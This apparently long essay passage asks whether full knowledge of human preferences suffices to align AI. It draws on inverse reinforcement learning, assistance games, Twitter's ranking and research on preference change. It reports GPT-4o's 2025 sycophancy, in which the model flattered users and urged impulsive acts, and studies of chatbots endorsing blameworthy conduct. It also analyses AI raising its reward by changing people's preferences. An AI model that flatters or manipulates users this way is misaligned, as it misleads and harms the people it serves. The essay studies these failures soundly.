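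Whether the weights are also purely a moral choice depends on whether one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. If Arrow was right, there is no fact about whether Hugo gains more from B than Gina loses, and the developer can only decide how much each of them counts. If Sen was right, there may be such a fact, but the developer won't find it in the comparisons. For example, if Gina has a hangover and Hugo has an undiagnosed brain tumour, there is a strong reason to give more weight to Hugo's side of the disagreement, but his comparisons won't reveal it because he doesn't know about the tumour.

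## A robot that has observed everything a person does

People's comparisons of a model's answers are a small sample of what they do. Suppose a robot has a complete record of one person's behaviour, Vera's, and can predict what she would do in any situation. Vera wins all her games at a chess club. On Sunday she played her eight-year-old daughter, left her queen where the girl could take it, and lost. The robot had predicted the move, but to help Vera next Sunday, it also needs to know whether she made a mistake or wanted her daughter to win.

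### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Like economists who rely on revealed preference, they assumed that the observed person was acting optimally.

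Even under this assumption, the behaviour does not determine the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero for everything. If nothing Vera does can earn or lose a point, whatever she does earns the highest possible total. The zero reward therefore fits her behaviour, and would fit any other behaviour just as well. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell's algorithms try to pick, from the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives usable answers, but the researchers chose the rule rather than deriving it from the behaviour.

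Researchers can learn more about people's preferences if they assume that people choose with some randomness and make serious mistakes less often. One common version of this assumption applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a person's actions. If Vera drinks tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on 27%, the formula implies that tea is worth about 1 unit more to her than coffee. A reward of zero everywhere would imply an even split, so it no longer fits her choices.

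*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, works out which reward functions remain possible for such a person in a given environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to more general sets of situations and actions, and finds two remaining ambiguities. One is harmless, because it concerns situations that never arise. The other is potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing the expected total. Suppose one reward function counts only the result of a chess game, while another also gives 5 points for taking a pawn and removes them on the next move. Both lead to the same play. But in a variant of chess that ended as soon as someone took a pawn, nothing would cancel the 5 points, and a robot using the second function would tell Vera to take pawns. The robot could find out which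 function was right by watching her play the variant.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that watching people in more environments would not remove. It arises once people can be irrational in systematic ways. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including every bias, blind spot and lapse. Together R and p produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

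p(R) = π.

The robot knows Vera's policy π completely, so it would learn nothing by watching her more. It has to find both the planner p and the reward function R from the single equation p(R) = π, which is like finding two numbers from their product. Any reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces π whatever the person wants. At least four explanations fit all of Vera's games.

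| What Vera wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To win every game | Well at the club, carelessly at home |
| To beat the club players and lose to her daughter | Always by the best available move |
| To lose to the club players and beat her daughter | Always by the worst available move |
| Nothing | By a fixed list of moves, whatever she wants |

A perfectly rational chess player who wants her daughter to win would leave the queen because that move best serves her goal. A perfectly anti-rational player, who always chooses the move that serves her goal worst, would make the same moves for the rest of her life if she wanted her daughter to lose. An observer can also interpret anyone's behaviour as perfectly rational by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else.

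This matters once the robot has to act. Suppose Vera asks it to choose her next move, and it picks a winning move with probability q and a losing one otherwise. If she wants to lose, it fails her with probability q, and if she wants to win, it fails her with probability 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

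They also call their result an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. The comparison is loose, since what Vera wanted on Sunday seems to be a fact about her, not about what anyone ought to do.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Vera's behaviour is a million bits long. A computer can reproduce her behaviour from any explanation that fits by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The explanation that Vera wants nothing and follows a fixed list needs only the program for her behaviour and a short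 instruction, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

The correct explanation is probably longer. It has to separate what Vera wants from the mistakes she makes, and her behaviour alone does not show which is which. In experiments on anchoring, for example, people offered different prices for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size for each kind of good. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

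The result for opposite explanations doesn't depend on the conjecture. Anyone who has the correct planner and reward function can put a minus sign in front of both. The signs cancel, the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few bits longer. Even a few bits can matter, because the usual way of turning program lengths into probabilities halves the probability with each extra bit. Ten extra bits would make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and it isn't guaranteed to favour the correct explanation over its opposite.

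One objection is that the robot should look for the simplest account of the physical person instead of the simplest pair of planner and reward. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) quotes a reader, Veedrac, who suggested that simplicity might still distinguish someone who competently pursues a good outcome from someone who pursues a bad one and reliably fails. Armstrong replies that "Vera wants to win" would be an interpretation rather than a fact about the world, and that people find it natural because they instinctively interpret each other this way.

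An example in the earlier paper makes this reply less convincing. Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but Bob is behaving as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. If her decision came from a program that used only the cards, that would be good evidence that she wanted money. Someone would still have to work out what each part of the program stood for, which is much harder for a brain, but it looks like a question that research could answer. If so, there can be a fact about what Vera wanted, even though her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

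### What people assume about each other

Vera's husband could easily explain the game. She wins at her club, so if she loses her queen to a child, she has probably let the child win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree. Since their theorem also applies to human observers, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and each concerns which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples that include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes when the two conflict. They think a full list would be far too long to write by hand.

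People disagree about how many assumptions a robot would need. Armstrong presents the argument in plainer terms in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, and a reader replied in the comments that a few obvious constraints would eliminate most of the absurd explanations. The reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, and argued that any reward function that ranked self-injury above the sandwich was surely wrong. Armstrong answered that each example like this rules out some reward functions but leaves a great many, including many simpler than the right one. Another commenter pointed out that plausible constraints can mislead. If a robot assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want, and their actions are making a terrible future more likely, the robot should infer that they want that future.

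The theorem leaves this disagreement open because it shows only that a robot needs some assumption besides simplicity, and one good assumption might provide most of what the robot needs.

Vera could tell the robot that she let her daughter win. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner that doesn't depend on what Vera wants can produce her words as easily as her moves. She may also have told her daughter that losing the queen was a terrible blunder. To learn from what she says, the robot has to assume that she was pretending with her daughter and is being honest now. Nearly everyone who knew the family would make this modest assumption.

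A language model may have learned many assumptions of this kind, because human writing is full of explanations of why people did things. A model that reads a description of Vera's game can suggest that she let her daughter win. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since human writing supplies assumptions that the chess moves do not. But the theorem becomes much less of an obstacle in practice, because nobody has to write out the assumptions.

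But the model has learned how people explain each other's behaviour, and their explanations differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite an experiment on the Allais problem in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If Vera makes the common pair of choices in that problem, a robot could find support in human writing for treating them either as her considered preference or as a mistake to correct.

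### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

A system can also know a person's preferences and mistakes and use both for another purpose. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video had five features that matched users' preferences to some degree and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploited their irrationalities. Users were more likely to finish a video if it fitted them on either set of features, but they benefited only from the features that matched their preferences.

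| Aim of a system that knew everything about the user | Chance that the user finished the video | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Get the user to finish the video | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Choose the video that best fits the user's preferences | About 46% | About +3 |

Zero represents the value of doing something else with the time. The two systems had the same knowledge and differed only in how they used it. The simulation is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on real users, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas for both finishing and benefit.

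### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes serving the person part of the robot's task from the start. A robot that watches someone every morning may learn that they want coffee, but it should bring them coffee instead of wanting coffee itself. In the paper's model, which researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

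In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items of her choice. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples.

- If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she probably likes staples much better, and makes 90 more. The total is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9.
- If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally, and makes 50 of each. The total is 51.

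Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 to inform the robot and gains much more later. Making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). A human who acted as though the robot were not there would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people ignore the robot in this way, so it doesn't account for their reasons to teach. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, robots also served the human better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

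The robot's ignorance of θ is the only source of conflict in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if designers could specify the correct reward function, they could program it into the robot. The robot would then only have to optimise that function, so the model's assumptions guarantee that complete knowledge of human preferences is sufficient.

This result depends on substantial assumptions about the human. She has a single reward function, knows it, and keeps it throughout the game. Sartre's student, who could not rank his mother against his country, has no θ to communicate. The human and the robot also begin with the same probabilities for θ, and the best pair of strategies requires them to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice.

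The robot also has to know how a human with a given θ would act. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some model of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore still applies to assistance games, which assume a planner and learn the reward. A robot that wrongly assumed that Vera played perfectly would become certain that she had wanted to lose.

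### Building houses with an unknown plan

For years researchers solved only assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

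A standard reinforcement learning method easily built houses from a known plan. When the plan was hidden from the assistant, the same method's assistants built at most 7% of the house, and one version learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses had lost points. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the plan and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to search for useful moves. Its assistant built about 27% of the house, and with its help a simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

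To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build. They compared several models with recordings of five people.

| Model of the human | Error in predicting real actions | House completed after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 12.23 | 79% |
| Reward maximiser that searches ahead | 6.85 | 82% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 9% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 26% |
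| Real people | – | 25% |

The models that pursued the goal most efficiently were the worst at predicting people, which is a problem for methods that infer what people want by assuming they act efficiently. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the combination of imitation and search. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. But every player was given a blueprint and so had a complete, fixed goal, which people who ask an assistant for help with a career or a marriage rarely have.

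### What the human's actions can convey

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well any assistant could do in a game where the human's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the human acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The human therefore needs a rule for how to act on each preference, and the assistant needs a rule for how to respond to each action.

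With 10 possible preferences, 3 actions for the human and 4 for the assistant, there are 3^10 × 4^3 pairs of rules, or about 3.8 million. The problem is difficult because three actions have to represent ten preferences. If the assistant could see the preference, the human and the assistant would only have to compare 12 pairs of actions in each round.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of rules would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large family of problems that now seem hard. This limit applies even if a single planner chooses both rules, though algorithms may do much better in typical games.

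The total shortfall from 63% grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. If the human and the assistant begin with a shared code, it falls to about 100 points. But the assistant learns how much reward it earned in every round. A real assistant might get only a rating or a thank-you, and would have to infer the reward from that.

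Games are much easier to solve when one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for these cases. Planning in the general game is still too slow to do while the robot is running.

### Many people and many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication people and AI agents need when there are many of them. Suppose N agents have M tasks, each with its own objective and at most D possible states of the world. The agents may begin with different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can achieve this with a number of messages proportional to at most

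MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one task and two agents, this simplifies to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constant factors. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But a task with only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so the first term is far larger. Nayebi contrasts this with Scott Aaronson's earlier result that two agents who start with the same beliefs need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 here, however many states there are. Assistance games assume such shared beliefs, and Nayebi treats them as a special case.

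The formula is an upper bound, so cleverer agents might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that nothing can speed up alignment when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential slowdowns.

These bounds measure how much communication agents need to reach agreement, much as Hurwicz's theorems measure how much they need to confirm that a trade is efficient. An agent that already knew everyone's preferences and beliefs would not need that communication. But Nayebi's agents agree on each objective separately. A hospital's staff and its AI might end up agreeing on how much a new schedule would shorten waiting times and how much it would tire the nurses, and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

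## Systems trained on clicks and approval: Twitter's feed and GPT-4o

Vera's robot had a complete record of one person's behaviour. The companies that run social media feeds and chatbots have less complete records of hundreds of millions of people, and they train their systems on what those people click on and approve of. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

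### Engaging tweets and wanted tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between answers about the algorithm's selection and answers about the latest tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the answers about the latest tweets.

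| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

For the last row, users said of each tweet whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it (Milli et al., 2025, *PNAS Nexus* version). Overall, they wanted the algorithm's selection slightly more than the latest tweets, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets, so users' behaviour favoured the algorithm even though their stated preferences about political tweets did not.

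The effects on what people wanted are small, and the audit covered each feed at only a single point in time. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues note that a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on polarisation.

They also simulated a feed that kept, from about twenty tweets per user, the ten that the user said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore leave much of the hostility, although the twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from the other side.

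A later study suggests that a ranking algorithm can promote values that conflict with its users' own. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated moderately with those expressed by the accounts they followed (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in a replication Republicans' values slightly matched those the algorithm promoted.

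Likes and reposts fit people's stated values, but replies fit them much less well. People often reply to a post to argue with it, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. An angry reply may therefore bring the user more posts like the one that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism that still needs a causal test. Their evidence is thin because they recorded fewer than 1,000 reactions, and only about 7% were replies.

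### Impulses and considered judgement

People can engage with things they don't want because their impulses conflict with their considered judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it somewhere else. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

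Their model divides the user of a feed into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the reflective self still wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to the user, but the impulsive self moves on to each next item with probability p. An item that the reflective self wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The average number of items viewed is

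1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the user's average net gain is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The terms with q cover the items the reflective self wants, and the terms with p cover the rest. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed, and stays away if it expects a loss. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
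| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only how long people stay can't tell the more interesting feed from the one that is harder to stop, because both double the session to ten items. If the company keeps making the feed harder to stop, at some point the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how hard the feed is to stop, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net gain.

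The company in this model wants only to benefit its users, so it fails because it misreads their behaviour, not out of greed. Other data, such as surveys, could help it, but someone first has to decide that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this. The assumption seems right for the guest with the chips, but less obviously right for someone who believes he should work every evening and is happier when he gives in and watches videos.

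### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on a mix of reward signals, which reflect factors such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pooled from many users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

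Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and the company gives no figures for the effect of feedback alone, so its contribution is likely but unproven.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the users' approval and launched it. Users' approval had already served as a training signal, so a test that measured approval was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the model.

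OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with AI. Some had the potential to disempower users, for example by giving them a distorted picture of reality. Among conversations that users rated, the potentially disempowering ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The paper warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives.

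### Experiments with flattering chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models endorsed the behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

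The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma for which the forum had blamed the poster. They weren't told of that verdict, and they read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

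| | Imagined, 804 people | Imagined, 801 people | Real, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattering replies made people less willing to apologise or make amends, and people rated those replies more highly. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Participants often described the flattering chatbots as objective or fair. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected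 them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, so part of the difference may have come from criticism making people more contrite. They also did not establish who was at fault in the real quarrels, and someone who was in the right may not have been harmed by becoming less willing to apologise. The evidence that flattery misled people is stronger for the imagined dilemmas, which had an independent verdict, although participants had nothing at stake in them.

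### Would fuller data have been enough?

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that neither company knew what its users preferred. Twitter treated replies and time spent on a post as signs of preference, but its users said something different when researchers asked them. OpenAI learned whether people liked an answer, but not whether they would rather have an honest adviser than a flattering one. In its first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On this view, preferences were the right target and the companies needed better data about them.

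This defence is fairly convincing for Twitter, which could have learned much of what it was missing by asking, but less so for flattery. Suppose Ines quarrels with her brother and asks a chatbot who was right. It tells her that she was, so she never calls him, and a year later she is still pleased with the advice. She doesn't know that he was waiting to apologise, so her long-term satisfaction would not reveal the mistake. The company would have to know what she would prefer if she knew about her brother, which is an idealised preference rather than one she has now.

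Training a system to maximize long-term satisfaction also gives it more opportunity to increase its reward by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a reward function that depends on a person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can alter. The person may then value the same action differently after the change.

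In their two-state example, Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Each day, an AI can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Showing them is worth −100 to the original Bob and 100 to the converted one. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and the AI serves Bob for ten days.

| Preferences the AI tries to satisfy | Show conspiracy theories daily | Do nothing |
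|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start of each day | 800 | 0 |
| Those Bob ends up with | 1,000 | 0 |
| Those Bob had at the start | −1,000 | 0 |

The AI knows Bob's preferences in both states and exactly how they change, but it can't choose an action without deciding which preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the problem remains "even with full knowledge of human (stated) preferences". They compare using each day's preferences to training recommender systems on clicks. Using the final preferences resembles how chatbots are usually trained, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

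Looking further ahead makes the problem worse in Bob's case. Judged by each day's preferences, converting him is worth −100 over one day and 0 over two, so the total is positive only over three days or more. Clickbait, by contrast, raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has less reason to use it. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction might therefore prevent some kinds of harmful influence and encourage others.

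Using Bob's initial preferences seems safer, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned them, the AI would keep him one, and would even convert him back if he lost interest. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then dislikes.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob, because his conversion looks like manipulation. But the same numbers would also describe someone who hates his first piano lessons, comes to love playing, and loses interest whenever the lessons stop. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for such cases. One of the most cautious would protect Bob but also forbid the piano lessons. It permits the AI to act only if the person, in every state they could be in, would find the results at least as good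 as those of doing nothing.

Bob may also have preferences about his own preferences, such as a wish that nobody turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express these directly. Adding them would help if Bob objected to the AI's methods both before and after his conversion, for example because it had lied to him, but not if the converted Bob were grateful.

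X's feed does seem to influence its users' opinions, though much less dramatically. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important. Switching it off had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The researchers detected no effect on party allegiance, which the University of St.Gallen suggests may take longer to shift.

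This persistence also complicates the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues compared the algorithm's selections with a chronological feed of tweets from accounts users followed, but earlier recommendations had probably influenced whom they followed. The chronological feed is therefore not a record of what users wanted before the algorithm affected them.

### A proposal to govern the influence

Since AI systems will influence people's preferences anyway, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to set limits on how they do it. In their model, preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's identity to abstract values. The model tracks the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs b. All three can change with the AI's action a and with the design of the interaction m, such as how the system frames a choice:

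(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

The AI tries to increase the person's well-being within several constraints. Inner coherence limits the total conflict between layers over time, so a system should not satisfy momentary wants if doing so keeps undermining the person's values. Reflective endorsement limits how much the person may regret the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with. The proposal also calls for preferences based on accurate beliefs and for protection against manipulation.

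Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, because he regrets nothing after his conversion. Inner coherence might not either, since a conspiracy theorist's wants and values can fit together well. The requirements about beliefs and manipulation would have to protect him, whether or not the converted Bob wanted them. Kanwal and Tran also define well-being to include objective aspects of a good life as well as satisfied preferences. Their proposal therefore abandons the claim that complete knowledge of preferences is sufficient. It is also only a sketch, and designers would still have to choose how to measure conflict and regret and how much of each to allow.

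### Adaptive preferences

People's preferences can also adjust to their circumstances without anyone intending it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they form because people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they don't notice, and he distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

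In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen also distrusted contentment as a measure of how well deprived people are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier. The survey covered health rather than preferences, and it can't prove his explanation.

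In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished village women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. They didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them about health and their rights. They then became much more dissatisfied. By the standard of satisfied preferences, the programme had made them worse off, at least until their conditions improved.

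Nussbaum did not think all adaptation is bad. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. So giving up a wish for something unattainable doesn't show that the new preference is defective. To tell which adapted preferences are defective, Nussbaum relied on a list of central capabilities, such as being able to have good health and adequate nourishment, which she thought everyone should have whether or not they currently want them.

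The government programme changed what the women wanted, just as the AI changed what Bob wanted. An AI that knew the women's preferences before and after the programme would still need a reason to give more weight to the later ones. One possible reason is that the women now knew the truth about their water, and another is that clean water was good for them before they wanted it.

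## Two substitutes for actual preferences: the fully informed adviser and the norms of a role

An AI that served only the earlier preferences of the village women in Andhra Pradesh would have had no reason to do anything about their water. One way to repair the sufficiency claim is to have the AI follow idealised preferences, meaning what people would prefer under better conditions, such as full information and clear thought. Philosophers have long debated this idea, mostly without AI in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose that we stop treating preferences as the target. They would instead hold each AI system to norms that suit its job, much as patients hold a doctor to the norms of medicine.

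### The informed self as adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Clear fluids would help, but he doesn't want them. Railton offers a way to define what is good for him:

1. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings.
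2. Ask what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he had to take Lonnie's place.
3. Whatever would satisfy that wish is good for Lonnie.

The adviser chooses for Lonnie rather than for himself, because what he wants for himself might be useless to Lonnie. As Railton points out, someone who knows everything has no use for more information, but the person he advises may need it badly.

This account handles the case of Ines well. She never called her brother after a chatbot took her side in their quarrel, but an Ines who knew that he was waiting to apologise would want her actual self to call. The account also explains why people care about such advice, since someone who learns that she wouldn't want something if she understood it better usually reconsiders.

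Railton defines what is good for a person, which he distinguishes from what is morally good. He accepts that some people might flourish through things that others find repulsive. If so, he would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they benefit the people who flourish through them.

### Can one mind compare every life?

Lonnie-Plus has an easy question to answer. Suppose instead that Marta is deciding whether to enter a convent or become a trial lawyer. Marta-Plus has to know what each life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, divides Sobel's argument according to how the adviser learns about the lives. In Marta's case there are three possibilities:

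- Marta-Plus studies both lives without living them. She may then miss something that people learn only from experience.
- She lives them in turn and remembers each. If she practises law first, she will enter the convent with thirty years of courtrooms behind her, and won't find out what it is like for a woman who has known little else.
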